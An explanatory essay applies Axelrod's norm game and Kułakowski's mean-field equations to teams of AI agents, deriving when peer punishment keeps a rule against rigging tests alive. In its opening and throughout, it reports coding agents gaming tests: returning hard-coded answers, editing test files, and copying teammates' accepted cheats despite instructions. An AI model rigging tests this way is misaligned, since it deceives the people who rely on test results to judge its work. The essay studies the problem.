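# Can Axelrod's norm game predict when AI agents will keep rules by punishing each other?

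## Norms, punishment and Axelrod's 1986 game

The norm game models how a group keeps or loses a rule when no central authority enforces it. Each member can break the rule for private gain, and each can punish a member it has seen breaking the rule, at a loss to itself. The political scientist Robert Axelrod introduced the game in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986) to study how rules of conduct take hold among people and how they disappear. The same question now applies to AI agents, because many of them work in teams with little human direction and build on one another's output.

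Coding agents that must write programs to pass a set of tests can cheat by writing code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer, or by editing the test file. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, observed outright cheating of this kind by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents running the same OpenAI model problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass, and told every agent not to rig it. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that was labelled as accepted in the record, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

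Vaid let some honest agents post warnings. Suppose they could also penalise cheating. An agent that found a rigged submission could use part of its own working budget to report it, and the report would take credit away from the agent that cheated. Would the rule against rigging tests survive in that team, or would the reports stop and cheating spread?

The norm game can predict when AI agents will keep rules by punishing each other if the agents punish the cheating they see and cheat less after being punished, and if someone first measures how quickly they do each. Many AI agents either don't punish the cheating they see or don't cheat less after punishment, and for them the prediction changes or fails entirely.

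Experiments so far have had mixed results. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, found that explicit punishment led simulated agents to develop a cooperative norm. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the option to punish slightly lowered AI agents' contributions in a public goods game, in which players put tokens into a common pot that benefits everyone. Contributions fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens at every model size tested. When people play the game, the option to punish raises contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens.

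### Norms, costly punishment and LLM agents

Axelrod defined a norm as existing in a group to the extent that members generally follow a pattern of behaviour and are "often punished" when caught departing from it. Both conditions are matters of degree, so a norm can be strong, weak or disappearing. The definition doesn't depend on what anyone believes or feels about the rule, which makes it easier to apply to AI agents, whose beliefs and feelings are hard to establish. Under this definition, an instruction in an agent's prompt does not by itself make a norm. Vaid's teams all had the instruction, but nobody punished cheats, and after one cheat was accepted hardly anyone complied.

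Costly punishment harms a rule-breaker at a cost to the punisher. *Internal vs. External* (2026), a comparison of ways to design rules for groups of AI agents, gives a typical case in which the punisher gives up one token and the target loses three. It distinguishes this from administrative penalties, which an overseer or the surrounding software imposes. A system that automatically docks credit for a rigged test involves no costly punishment between peers, so the norm game does not model it.

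Punishing also puts the punisher at a disadvantage. In the coding team, an agent that reports a cheat has less budget left for its own work, while a silent teammate gets the same honest test results and keeps its full budget. Following the rule but leaving the punishing to others is called second-order free-riding (first-order free-riding is breaking the rule). *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* traces the problem to the fact that punishment is itself a collective effort, which agents can shirk just as they can shirk the effort it protects. According to *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, compliers who do not punish displace those who do over time, until too few punishers remain to hold back the violators. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) points out the same dilemma for AI agents that can sanction one another, since each might prefer to leave the sanctioning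 to others.

The agents here are LLM agents, programs that act through a large language model (LLM). The model receives a description of the situation and writes out the next action, which the surrounding software carries out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors, treats this ability to act and directly affect other systems as the main difference between agents and earlier generative AI.

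Most LLM agents run with fixed weights, which are the numbers set in training. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes this to the cost and complexity of continual updating. Such an agent can learn during use only through its prompt, its context or an external memory, but this can still change its behaviour a good deal. Some agents do update their weights during use, and *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. Keeping past attempts in the context raised an agent's mean success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%, and updating the weights as well raised it to 51.6%.

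### The rules of the game

Axelrod's simulation has 20 players, each with two traits. Boldness is readiness to break the rule. Vengefulness is the probability that a player punishes a violation it has seen. Each trait takes one of eight values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/7, and the starting values are random. The traits are independent, so a player can be both a frequent violator and an eager punisher. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt the program and described its steps in detail.

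Every player gets four chances to break the rule in each generation. For each chance, the program draws a number S uniformly between 0 and 1, which is the probability that any given other player will see the violation. The player knows S before choosing, and breaks the rule if S is below its boldness. A player with boldness 2/7 therefore breaks the rule only when S is under about 0.29, and a player with boldness 0 always complies.

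A violation earns the violator a temptation payoff of 3 points (T = 3) and takes 1 point from each of the other 19 players (H = −1). Each of them sees the violation with probability S, and whoever sees it punishes with a probability equal to their own vengefulness. Each punishment takes 9 points from the violator (P = −9) and 2 from the punisher (E = −2). The punishment ratio, the violator's loss divided by the punisher's, is therefore 4.5.

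Under these payoffs, a violation benefits the violator but harms the group, because the violator gains 3 points and the other players lose 19 in total. If all 20 players always comply, each finishes the generation with 0 points. If they all violate at every chance and nobody punishes, each finishes with −64, having gained 12 points from their own violations and lost 76 to those of the other 19 players.

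Axelrod worked through the score of one player with boldness 2/7 and vengefulness 4/7. It had four chances to break the rule and did so once, because S was low enough only that time. One other player saw this and punished it.

| Event | Points each time | Times | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player breaks the rule | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Another player punishes it | −9 | 1 | −9 |
| Other players break the rule | −1 | 36 | −36 |
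| The player punishes others | −2 | 9 | −18 |
| Score | | | −60 |

More than half of the loss came from other players' violations, which this player could do nothing about within the generation. The player lost another 18 points by punishing others. A second-order free-rider, identical except for a vengefulness of 0, would have kept those 18 points and finished on −42.

A player's score determines how many copies of itself it leaves in the next generation. A player at least one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above the average leaves two, a player at least one standard deviation below leaves none, and everyone else leaves one. Axelrod held the group at 20 but did not specify how; Galan and Izquierdo removed or duplicated players at random to restore that number. Players can also mutate when copied. The program stores each trait as three binary digits, and each digit has a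 1% chance of flipping, so on average a little more than one digit changes per generation across the whole group. All scores return to zero before the next generation plays.

Players don't learn in this process. Each keeps its traits for life, and the group changes only because some strategies leave more copies than others. An LLM agent, by contrast, can read about a teammate's punishment and behave differently on the next task. The closest real counterpart is probably an operator who compares several models or prompts, runs more copies of those that scored well and retires the rest. If the operator used only individual scores, this would select against agents that spend their budget on reports.

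### Five runs and the cycle behind them

Axelrod ran the simulation five times, for 100 generations each, and saw three different outcomes. Two runs ended with high boldness and almost no vengefulness, the opposite of a norm. Two others ended with little of either trait. In the last, boldness was close to zero and vengefulness was moderate, so a norm had partly formed. Axelrod interpreted the three outcomes as stages in one sequence of events, with the runs ending at different points in it.

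Boldness falls first because the average violation initially loses a player more points to punishment than it gains. Average vengefulness starts at about 1/2, so a violation with visibility S attracts 19 × S × 1/2 punishments on average. At 9 points each, the expected loss is 85.5 × S. The gain is 3 points, so a violation is worthwhile only if S is below about 0.035. But even a player with the lowest boldness above zero, 1/7, accepts any S up to 0.14, and its average violation gains 3 points and loses about 6 to punishment. Bolder players do much worse and leave few copies.

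With violations now rare, vengefulness declines. A player who punishes a violator loses 2 points and gets no direct return. Selection works on relative scores, so the violator's 9-point loss does help the punisher, but it helps the rest of the group just as much. A single punishment lowers the average score of the 20 players by 11/20, or 0.55 points, while the punisher's own score drops by 2, so the punisher loses ground to everyone except its target. The decline is gradual because vengeful players lose points this way only when there is a violation to punish.

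Boldness eventually rises again. Once average vengefulness drops below about a quarter, a player with boldness 1/7 gains more from its violations than it loses. Below 1/57, or roughly 0.02, a violator gains more than it loses even if every other player is certain to see the violation. As violations multiply, the few vengeful players left have far more to punish and lose more by doing so. Boldness therefore recovers after its fall, but vengefulness has no comparable way to recover. Axelrod concluded that the norm collapses in the long run, and Galan and Izquierdo later confirmed this with a thousand much longer runs. Axelrod also looked for remedies, including metanorms, which are norms of punishing those who fail to punish.

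In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024) had seven GPT-4 agents play a version of this game in which they chose whether to take a test honestly or cheat. The payoffs were ten times Axelrod's, so cheating added 30 points on average, a punished agent lost 90, and the punisher lost 20. Each agent's prompt stated its traits in words, for example a vengefulness of "5 out of 7". The program revealed all cheating, so the agents did not have to weigh S, the chance of being seen. They discussed the scores in turn before deciding whether to punish anyone.

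Agents punished most in groups where both traits were high, though some of those groups did not punish at all. Where nearly everyone had cheated, agents punished those who had punished cheating, on the grounds that they were disturbing the order. Horiguchi and colleagues count this as a kind of metanorm, but it protects violators, so it works against the rule that Axelrod's metanorms would defend. When they added selection by score, the average traits circled around middling values for 40 generations, and the norm neither settled nor clearly collapsed. It is hard to conclude much from this, because there were only seven agents and one of them received a random new trait value in every generation, so chance strongly affected the outcome.

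Horiguchi and colleagues also kept Axelrod's punishment ratio of 4.5, so their experiment doesn't show how much punishment would have been enough. Axelrod didn't report a threshold either, meaning a strength of punishment above which the rule survives and below which it collapses. The break-even points worked out above, a quarter and 1/57, show when a player gains by violating the rule at a given level of vengefulness, but with Axelrod's payoffs selection keeps reducing vengefulness both above and below them.

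That result comes from a later version of the game, in the physicist Krzysztof Kułakowski's *The norm game in a mean-field society* (2008). It kept the name but dropped the payoffs and the copying of agents according to their score. Agents instead switch between complying, violating and punishing at certain rates, and seeing violations go unpunished provokes some of them to start punishing, an effect absent from Axelrod's game. When only those who obey the rule can punish, the rates alone determine whether, in the long run, everybody violates and nobody punishes or some compliance and punishment persist.

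## Deriving the boundary between collapse and rule-keeping

In Kułakowski's model, a share x of the group are compliers, who follow the rule without punishing, a share y are punishers, who follow it and punish, and a share z are violators, so x + y + z = 1. The switching rates are constant. To find out whether the rule can survive, suppose nearly everyone breaks it and only a few punishers are left. The group ends up with some lasting compliance if the number of punishers grows, and loses the rule if it shrinks.

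### What "mean-field" assumes

The model is a mean-field model, which means that every agent meets every other agent equally often. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) describes this as "everybody interacting with everybody else". The model also assumes a group large enough that any randomness in individual agents' actions averages out, so an ordinary equation can describe how the shares change. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) uses the same approach to follow the proportions of correct, uncertain and hallucinating agents in a network of LLM agents. The drawback is that the equations ignore who works with whom.

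Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, tested how large a group of LLM agents must be for mean-field equations to predict its behavior. Their simulated agents met in pairs and scored points for choosing the same word. The researchers measured how likely each model was to pick each word after every possible history, and put those probabilities into the equations. Above a certain group size, the simulations always ended as the equations predicted. In smaller groups, chance events early in a run often decided the result. The threshold ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words, so a coding team of 20 could be large enough with one model and much too small with another.

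### The equations

Four rates govern the moves between the shares.

| Rate | Move | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation rate (a) | Complier becomes violator | None |
| Punishment effect (b) | Violator becomes complier | Meets punishers |
| Punisher drop-out rate (c) | Punisher becomes complier | Meets violators |
| Provocation rate (e) | Complier becomes punisher | Sees violators |

Written as equations, where dz/dt is the speed at which z changes, they are:

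dz/dt = a x − b z y

dy/dt = −c y z + e x z

The term b z y is a product because a punishment requires both a violator and a punisher. Halving either share halves the flow of violators back to compliance. Punishers can't turn into violators directly. They must first stop punishing and become compliers, who can then be tempted to break the rules.

Kułakowski sets e to 1, which only fixes the unit of time. One unit is the average time a complier would take to start punishing if everyone around it broke the rule and temptation had no effect. Keeping e as a letter is still useful because it may be zero in some groups.

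The rates measure changes in behaviour, not payoffs, and *The norm game on a model network* (Rybak, Dydejczyk and Kułakowski, 2009) makes the same point about a related model. Axelrod's fine of 9 points therefore doesn't determine b. If agents carry on cheating after losing 9 points, b is zero, and if a mild rebuke stops them, b is high. The equations also leave out copying. Seeing a violation can only provoke an agent to punish, whereas most of Vaid's agents copied a teammate's cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected.

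### Where the group can come to rest

At a fixed point, neither z nor y changes, so both rates of change are zero. The second equation can then be written as z (e x − c y) = 0, so either nobody violates or e x = c y.

If nobody violates, the first equation reduces to a x = 0, so there are no compliers either and everyone is a punisher. This fixed point is never stable. Once a few agents break the rule, some punishers stop punishing, temptation turns some of these compliers into violators, and the group moves away from the fixed point.

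If e x = c y, then x = c y / e. Putting this into the first equation gives y (a c / e − b z) = 0, which has two solutions. One is y = 0, which makes x zero as well and leaves z = 1. Everybody violates and nobody punishes, so this is collapse. The other is the rule-keeping solution:

z = a c / (b e)

y = e (1 − z) / (c + e)

x = c (1 − z) / (c + e)

A share can't be negative, so rule-keeping is possible only if z is below 1, which means that b e must exceed a c.

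When a = 1, b = 2, c = 0.6 and e = 1, a c is 0.6 and b e is 2, so z = 0.30. The remaining 70% of the group consists of punishers (0.7 / 1.6, or about 44% of the group) and compliers (about 26%). Agents keep switching roles, but the flows balance. In each unit of time, temptation turns about 26% of the group into violators, and punishment brings the same number back.

With a weaker punishment of b = 0.5, the formula gives z = 1.2, which is impossible, so the rule-keeping solution no longer exists and the group collapses.

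Stronger punishment reduces violations but does not change the share of rule-followers who punish. That share is e / (c + e), or 62.5% with these numbers, whatever the values of a and b.

### When a few punishers can multiply

The algebra so far shows where the group can rest but not where it will go. Near collapse, z is almost 1 and both x and y are tiny. Setting z to 1 in the flows between the shares gives:

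dx/dt ≈ −(a + e) x + (b + c) y

dy/dt ≈ e x − c y

The four coefficients form the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small disturbance grows or shrinks. Its two eigenvalues are the growth rates of the disturbance. Their sum is −(a + c + e), which is always negative. Their product is the determinant:

(a + e) c − e (b + c) = a c − b e

If a c is larger than b e, the product of the two growth rates is positive. Their sum is negative, so both rates must be negative, which means the few compliers and punishers die out and collapse is stable. If b e is larger, one growth rate is positive, and the few punishers start to multiply. The boundary between collapse and rule-keeping is therefore b e = a c. The same calculation at the rule-keeping solution gives a determinant of a c (1 − z), which is positive whenever that solution exists. So rule-keeping becomes possible exactly where collapse stops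 being stable, and the two are never stable together.

Epidemiologists express such a threshold more intuitively, using the basic reproduction number. *Dose-response relationships for environmentally mediated infectious disease transmission models* defines this as the average number of new cases that one typical case causes in a fully susceptible population. The disease spreads if the number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

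The same count works for a lone punisher among violators. It punishes for 1/c units of time and turns b/c violators into compliers. It then becomes a complier too, so it leaves 1 + b/c compliers. Each of these is provoked into punishing before it is tempted with probability e / (a + e). With b = 2, the punisher leaves about 4.3 compliers, half of whom start punishing, so one punisher leads to about 2.2 new ones. With b = 0.5, one punisher leads to only 0.92 new ones, and the punishers slowly disappear. Setting the number of new punishers per punisher equal to 1 gives b e = a c again.

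### Just past the boundary, most agents still violate

An operator who strengthens punishment until the group barely crosses the boundary will see little improvement. At b e = 1.1 a c, 91% of agents still violate. To reach 90% compliance, counting punishers as well as compliers, b e has to be ten times a c. In the worked example, b would have to rise from 2 to 6.

Reaching 90% compliance can take much more than that. In the basic model, punishers drop out only when there are violators to punish. Kułakowski also considers a version in which they drop out at a constant rate, with −c y in place of −c y z. This might suit agents that stop reporting cheats because the last one is no longer in their context. At collapse z is 1, so the two expressions are equal and the boundary stays the same. Inside the rule-keeping phase, however, z becomes the square root of a c / (b e), so 90% compliance requires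 b e to be a hundred times a c.

| b e divided by a c | Violators in the basic model | Violators with constant drop-out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 100% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 91% | 95% |
| 2 | 50% | 71% |
| 3.3 | 30% | 55% |
| 10 | 10% | 32% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% |

The number of violators depends only on the ratio, so halving the temptation rate or the drop-out rate lowers it as much as doubling the effect of punishment. Kułakowski found the same collapse boundary for two groups that punish only each other's violators, as code writers and reviewers might.

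Both versions assume that a violation is just as provoking when everybody cheats as when almost nobody does. In *Cops or robbers*, Kułakowski (2008) instead multiplied e x z by 1 − z, so that provocation fades as violations spread. Collapse is then always stable, because nobody feels provoked in a group made up entirely of violators. Rule-keeping requires z (1 − z) = a c / (b e). Since z (1 − z) is never more than 1/4, b e must be at least four times a c.

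With a = 1, c = 0.6 and e = 1, the minimum b is now 2.4. The group with b = 2, which settled at 30% violators in the basic model, collapses. At b = 2.4 the group can sustain at most 50% compliance, so if punishment gradually weakens past this point, compliance drops from 50% to zero. Strengthening punishment again does not restore compliance, because collapse is stable at every b. With constant drop-out as well, b e must be at least 6.75 times a c. *The norm game* (Kułakowski and Dydejczyk, 2008) also found a jump on networks.

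AI agents may switch between collapse and rule-keeping even less gradually. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026), 20 agents running Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose among 16 positions. A reward drew them towards one position, and a control bonus drew them towards the required position. Whenever the bonus exceeded the largest reward, all 20 agents took the required position in every run. When the reward was much larger, they gathered at or near its peak. When the two were similar, runs with identical settings could end in opposite results. In one case, seven runs ended near the reward's peak and one ended in almost perfect compliance.

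Qian's agents could not punish one another, and they earned extra for standing where their neighbours stood, which by itself encourages all-or-nothing outcomes. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt the smooth percentages in the table. If all the agents run the same model and respond to a penalty in the same way, b may stay close to zero until the penalty reaches a certain size, then jump to a very high value.

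### Short trials mislead near the boundary

A group's settling time is how long its distance from the final state takes to shrink to about 37% of what it was. Kułakowski showed that this time becomes infinite at the boundary. Punishers only just replace themselves there, so their number hardly changes.

With a = 1, c = 0.6 and e = 1, the boundary lies at b = 0.6. The settling time is about 5 units at b = 2, about 45 at b = 0.66 (10% above the boundary), and more than 400 at 1% above the boundary. Settling is also slow below the boundary. At b = 0.5 the settling time is about 26 units, so near the end of a collapse the share of agents still following the rule falls by only a third in ten units.

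Suppose one unit equals ten tasks in the coding team. A pilot of 100 tasks would be long enough at b = 2, but at b = 0.5 it could end with a fair number of agents still reporting cheats even though the rule was already bound to collapse.

Kułakowski also ran the equations with c = 0.6 and measured how long the shares took to come within 0.01 of their final values. This time peaked sharply at the boundary, and close to it the basic model took considerably longer than the version with constant drop-out. Very strong punishment also slows the basic model. At b = 60 it takes about 64 time units to settle, because agents start and stop punishing only when they meet violations, and violations have become rare. In a team that rarely cheats, a loss of punishers can therefore take a long time to become visible.

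The boundary also blurs in finite groups. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) measures how often an LLM agent accepts a word it already knows and how often it accepts one it doesn't. These rates give a critical line much like b e = a c. But the change across the line is sharp only in an infinite group, and the measured rates drifted during the runs. Near the boundary, a small drift in any of the norm game's four rates could move a group from one phase to the other.

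Experiments with human players have produced misleading early results of this kind. D'Orsogna, Kendall and colleagues (2013), in *Criminal Defectors Lead to the Emergence of Cooperation*, had students play a game in which they could steal from one another and report thefts. In one session, players who chose to steal could not also report thefts. By the eighth and ninth periods, 72% of the players neither stole nor let a theft go unreported. Theft then rose rapidly and stayed high until the end. An experimenter who stopped after nine periods would have recorded a success. Nobody measured the four rates, so we can't tell whether this group was close to a boundary.

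Rates can also change while a trial is running. In *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2024) ran a 40-round public goods game. Some groups could fine members who contributed little, and others could only send them disapproval points, which cost nobody anything. Contributions rose in both kinds of group over the first seven rounds, with no significant difference between them. They kept rising in the groups with fines, but in the groups with disapproval points they later fell to the level of groups with no sanctions. The players seem to have learned that disapproval had no consequences, so in the model's terms b declined during the game. Sparks and colleagues report that a review covering 237 games of this type included only three studies longer than 30 rounds.

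### Without provocation, punishment only buys time

If violations never provoke anyone to punish, e is zero, so b e is also zero and cannot exceed a c, whatever the value of b. Nobody replaces punishers who drop out. As long as there is any temptation and any dropping out, the group eventually collapses, however effective each punishment is.

Strong punishment delays the collapse. While violators are rare, their share stays near a x / (b y), so punishers disappear at a rate of about a c x / b. With a = 1, c = 0.6, b = 60 and half the group punishing at the start, the punishers run out after roughly 70 units of time. Making punishment ten times as effective makes the rule last about ten times as long. Violations are rare for most of that period, so a low violation rate does not show that the rule can last. The number of agents that have newly started to punish is a better sign.

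An operator can't assume provocation in AI agents. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, agents punished the highest contributors from the start, and the punishment they received in one round barely correlated with the punishment they gave in the next. This doesn't measure e directly, because receiving punishment is different from seeing a violation. But punishment that targets the most cooperative members and barely depends on punishment received is not provocation in the model's sense.

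### When violators can punish too

The collapse phase depends on the assumption that violators never punish. Kułakowski's paper also contains a model in which breaking the rule and punishing are independent, so that an agent may do both, as a police officer may drive drunk. Here z is the share of agents that violate and y is the share that punish, and the two can overlap:

dz/dt = a (1 − z) − b z y

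dy/dt = −c y z + e z (1 − y)

If everybody violates and nobody punishes, the second equation gives dy/dt = e, so punishment restarts immediately, because violators themselves object to other agents' violations. The group always settles at y = e / (c + e) and z = a / (a + b y). The level of violation varies with the parameters, but there is no collapse phase and therefore no boundary.

With a = 1, c = 0.6 and e = 1, this overlapping model gives 76% violators at b = 0.5, where the basic model gives complete collapse. At b = 2, it gives 44% violators, compared with 30% in the basic model, because temptation now affects punishers as well as agents that aren't punishing. Overlapping roles thus preserve some compliance when punishment is weak but allow more violations when it is strong. Making drop-out constant raises the figure at b = 2 to 52%, and Kułakowski found that this change made little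 difference to the overlapping model in general.

Research on crime that uses different equations supports the idea that violators who punish can prevent collapse. *Statistical physics of crime* (D'Orsogna and Perc, 2014) reviews a game in which players copy more successful ones and may commit crimes, report them, do both or do neither. In the deterministic version, a group with even a few members who both commit and report crimes always ends up free of crime, whatever the gains from crime, the penalties or the losses from retaliation. *Social Pressure and Environmental Effects on Networks* (2017) reports that cooperation rose dramatically in a network model when defectors could also police others.

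D'Orsogna and colleagues tested this with people. Every group reached a state with little theft when players could choose to both steal and report, but theft came to dominate when the rules excluded that choice. Removing the option to neither steal nor report did not have this effect, so having fewer choices doesn't by itself explain the result. Thieves often began reporting others before they stopped stealing, an intermediate step that the basic model lacks. The results match Kułakowski's overlapping model on whether the norm collapses but not on how much theft remains, since the model always leaves some violators.

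Provocation still matters in the overlapping model, because with e = 0 the punishers dwindle and everyone ends up violating. The lack of provocation also helps explain why Axelrod's norm collapsed even though violators could punish.

Kułakowski expects real groups to lie between the two models and recommends checking by experiment who punishes before applying either. In the coding team, the experiment would compare how often agents report a rigged test when they have recently cheated and when they have not. If agents that cheat never report others, the boundary b e = a c applies. If they report as often as everyone else, the overlapping model is the better choice. If they report others but less often than everyone else does, even a little reporting keeps punishment from ending completely, but it may be too little to keep the group far from collapse.

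If the operator lets only agents with a clean record file reports, the team will follow the model that can collapse, even if the operator didn't intend this. The comparison should also count only punishment aimed at cheating. Some of Horiguchi and colleagues' agents punished the punishers, which raises c and makes collapse more likely.

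## When punishers are selected by payoff: collapse and metanorms

In Kułakowski's model, some compliers start punishing when they see violations, no matter how much it lowers their own scores. If an operator instead copies the agents that score well and retires the rest, punishing lasts only if punishers outscore their rivals, and the boundary b e = a c no longer applies. Anyone using the norm game therefore has to find out what makes the agents punish before measuring any rates.

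Axelrod's game is the standard example of selection by payoff, and a simple inequality explains why it collapses.

### One punisher pays for every target

Suppose all n players have the same boldness and vengefulness, and one of them starts to punish slightly more than the rest. It has n − 1 targets and pays the cost of punishing, E, for each of them. A given rival suffers the punishment, P, only for its own violations. So for every P that a rival loses, the new punisher loses (n − 1) E. If P and E stand for the sizes of the two losses, without their minus signs, the new punisher gains on its rivals only if

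P > (n − 1) E

In Axelrod's group of 20, with E = 2, P would have to exceed 38, which means a punishment ratio (P/E) above 19. Axelrod set P at 9, which gives a ratio of 4.5.

This condition doesn't depend on how often the players break the rule, as long as they sometimes do. Each player gets one chance per round to break the rule, and a given teammate sees a player with boldness B break it B²/2 times per round on average. Both sides of the inequality contain this factor, so it cancels. Galan and Izquierdo also conclude that, with Axelrod's payoffs, a player in any uniform group with some boldness gains an advantage by punishing less. They add that punishing becomes even less advantageous as the group grows.

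Axelrod's ratio of 4.5 would be high enough for selection to favour punishers in a group of five or fewer. The three-to-one ratio common in experiments would be enough only in a group of two or three, and a group of 100 would need a ratio above 99. In a coding team of 20 where filing a report uses up 2% of an agent's budget, each report would have to take more than 38% of the cheating agent's budget for selection to favour the agents that file reports. Kułakowski's boundary, by contrast, doesn't depend on group size.

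In mixed groups the condition can be looser or stricter. Galan and Izquierdo give an example in which 18 players neither violate nor punish and two always violate. If one violator begins to punish every violation it sees, it has only one target. Its score falls from 2 points a round to 1, but its target's falls from 2 to −2.5 and the other 18 stay at −2, so the punisher has the highest score.

Second-order free-riders, which keep the rule but don't punish, are much harder to beat. Nobody punishes them, so a punisher that never breaks the rule earns less than they do at any punishment ratio. If most of the coding team is honest, the agents that file reports compete mainly with honest agents that don't, and a ratio above 19 might not be enough for the reporting agents to survive selection.

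Galan and Izquierdo also searched for stable states. They called a state stable if all players expect the same score and any single player that changed its traits would expect to score less than everyone else. Axelrod's plain game has only one such state, in which everybody has boldness 1 and vengefulness 0. A lone player with vengefulness 1 would see half of all violations and lose 19 points a round by punishing them, while each of the others would lose only 4.5. Their thousand simulated runs, of up to a million generations each, almost always ended in this collapse. The runs still differed widely during the first few hundred generations, so it isn't surprising that Axelrod's five short runs ended in three different ways.

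### Punishing those who let a violation pass

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, which lets players punish a player that sees a violation and ignores it. Each of the other 18 players, excluding the violator, notices the omission with the same probability S and may impose this "metapunishment". It takes 9 points from its target and 2 from the player that imposes it, the same as ordinary punishment. A single trait, vengefulness, governs both kinds of punishment.

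If everyone has vengefulness 1, a player who ignores a violation with visibility S loses 18 × 9 × S, or 162 × S, points on average, while punishing it loses the player 2 points. The player therefore does better by ignoring the violation only when S is below 1/81, or about 0.012.

Axelrod ran the metanorms game five times for 100 generations, and all five runs ended with low boldness and high vengefulness. He concluded that metanorms can prevent violations if the starting conditions are favourable enough. Galan and Izquierdo later showed that the game has two stable states if the traits can take any value between 0 and 1. One is total collapse, as in the plain game. In the other, everybody has vengefulness 1 and boldness 4/169, or about 0.024.

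This fraction comes from comparing a violator's score with a rival's. The violator gains 3 points and each rival loses 1, which puts the violator 4 points ahead. It then receives 19 × S punishments of 9 points each, losing 171 × S points. Each rival loses 2 × S points on average by punishing it, so the violator loses 169 × S points relative to that rival. A violation therefore improves its relative position only if S is below 4/169. A player that maximised its own score would violate only if S were below 3/171, or 1/57, so selection on relative scores makes players slightly bolder.

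The norm survives there by a narrow margin. At such low boldness, players commit only violations that are very hard to see, and a failure to punish one is just as hard for third parties to see. To find how much boldness the metanorm needs, suppose one player in a fully vengeful group stops punishing. That player is metapunished only if someone commits a violation, the player sees it, and a third player sees the player do nothing. For any given violator and third player, this happens B³/3 times a round on average.

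| Effect per round of one player ceasing to punish | That player | Each rival |
|---|---|---|
| Punishments that no longer happen | +19 B² | +4.5 B² |
| Metapunishment | −1,026 B³ | −12 B³ |

A player that forgives violations gains 14.5 B² on each rival and loses 1,014 B³, where B is the group's boldness. It falls behind only if B is above 14.5/1,014, or about 0.014. The group's boldness is 0.024, so forgiving players do worse than punishers, but they do better if boldness drops by more than 40%. As they spread, fewer players metapunish, so forgiving becomes an advantage at higher levels of boldness too. Galan and Izquierdo describe this region of very low boldness as an escape route that leads to collapse.

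### Why more temptation can strengthen the norm

The same calculation explains why, surprisingly, the norm held in almost all of 1,000 runs of 200,000 generations when Galan and Izquierdo raised the temptation payoff from 3 points to 10. With more to gain from violations, the players settle at a boldness of 11/169, or 0.065, more than four times what the metanorm needs. Violations are then more frequent and easier to see, so players that ignore them are caught more often. Weaker punishment of violators has much the same effect, because it also raises the level at which boldness settles.

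By contrast, the simulated norm collapsed quickly when Galan and Izquierdo cut the metanorm payoffs. They reduced metapunishment from 9 points to 0.9 and the metapunisher's own loss from 2 to 0.2. They considered these values more realistic, since people may grumble at a colleague who arrives late but seldom grumble at those who didn't complain. Boldness still settles at 0.024, but the metanorm now needs boldness of 0.14, so the stable state with a norm disappears.

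Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model*, call this collapse obvious, because a player may lose more points by punishing than by not punishing. They are right about the violations that actually occur, but the comparison depends on how many players can see the violation. Eighteen metapunishments of 0.9 points total 16.2 points, far more than the 2 points a player loses by punishing. The metanorm fails because players violate only when hardly anyone can see them.

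Axelrod also let players metapunish someone for ignoring a violation that the metapunishers themselves had not seen. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Establishing Norms with Metanorms in Distributed Computational Systems*, considered this unrealistic and required metapunishers to have seen the original violation. Their version also replaced reproduction with copying, so each poor performer took on the traits of a randomly chosen player with an above-average score. The norm held in every run of a million steps without the new requirement and collapsed in every run with it. Metapunishment under the requirement depends on one more unlikely sighting, so the metanorm needs a higher level of boldness, about 0.14, to work.

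| Version of the metanorms game | Boldness at which a fully vengeful group settles | Boldness needed to keep punishers |
|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's payoffs | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| Temptation of 10 instead of 3 | 0.065 | 0.014 |
| Metanorm payoffs cut tenfold | 0.024 | 0.14 |
| Metapunishers must have seen the violation | 0.024 | 0.14 |

Teams of AI agents may escape this problem, because software can record who looked at what. Suppose every agent on the coding team can see from the log which teammates opened a rigged submission and didn't report it. The agents could then spot the omission even when the cheat itself was hard to find. In a fully vengeful team with Axelrod's payoffs, an agent would lose 162 points for ignoring a cheat, instead of 162 × S, so it would always lose less by reporting it. The agents would still have to be willing to metapunish and to pick the right targets.

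### Losing punishers by chance

Even with Axelrod's own payoffs, the metanorm's success was usually temporary. When Galan and Izquierdo extended the runs from 100 generations to a million, the norm was nearly always in place after 100 generations but had usually collapsed by the end. Mahmoud and colleagues put the share of collapsed runs at nearly 70%.

This can happen even without selection against punishers. While nobody breaks the rule, all players score zero whatever their vengefulness, so chance decides which of them leave copies. In one run described by Mahmoud and colleagues, all 20 players had boldness 0 and 11 had vengefulness 1. One generation later, only seven had vengefulness 1, and average vengefulness had fallen from 0.71 to 0.55. Several unlucky generations in a row can leave so few punishers that a single bold mutant prospers and its copies take over.

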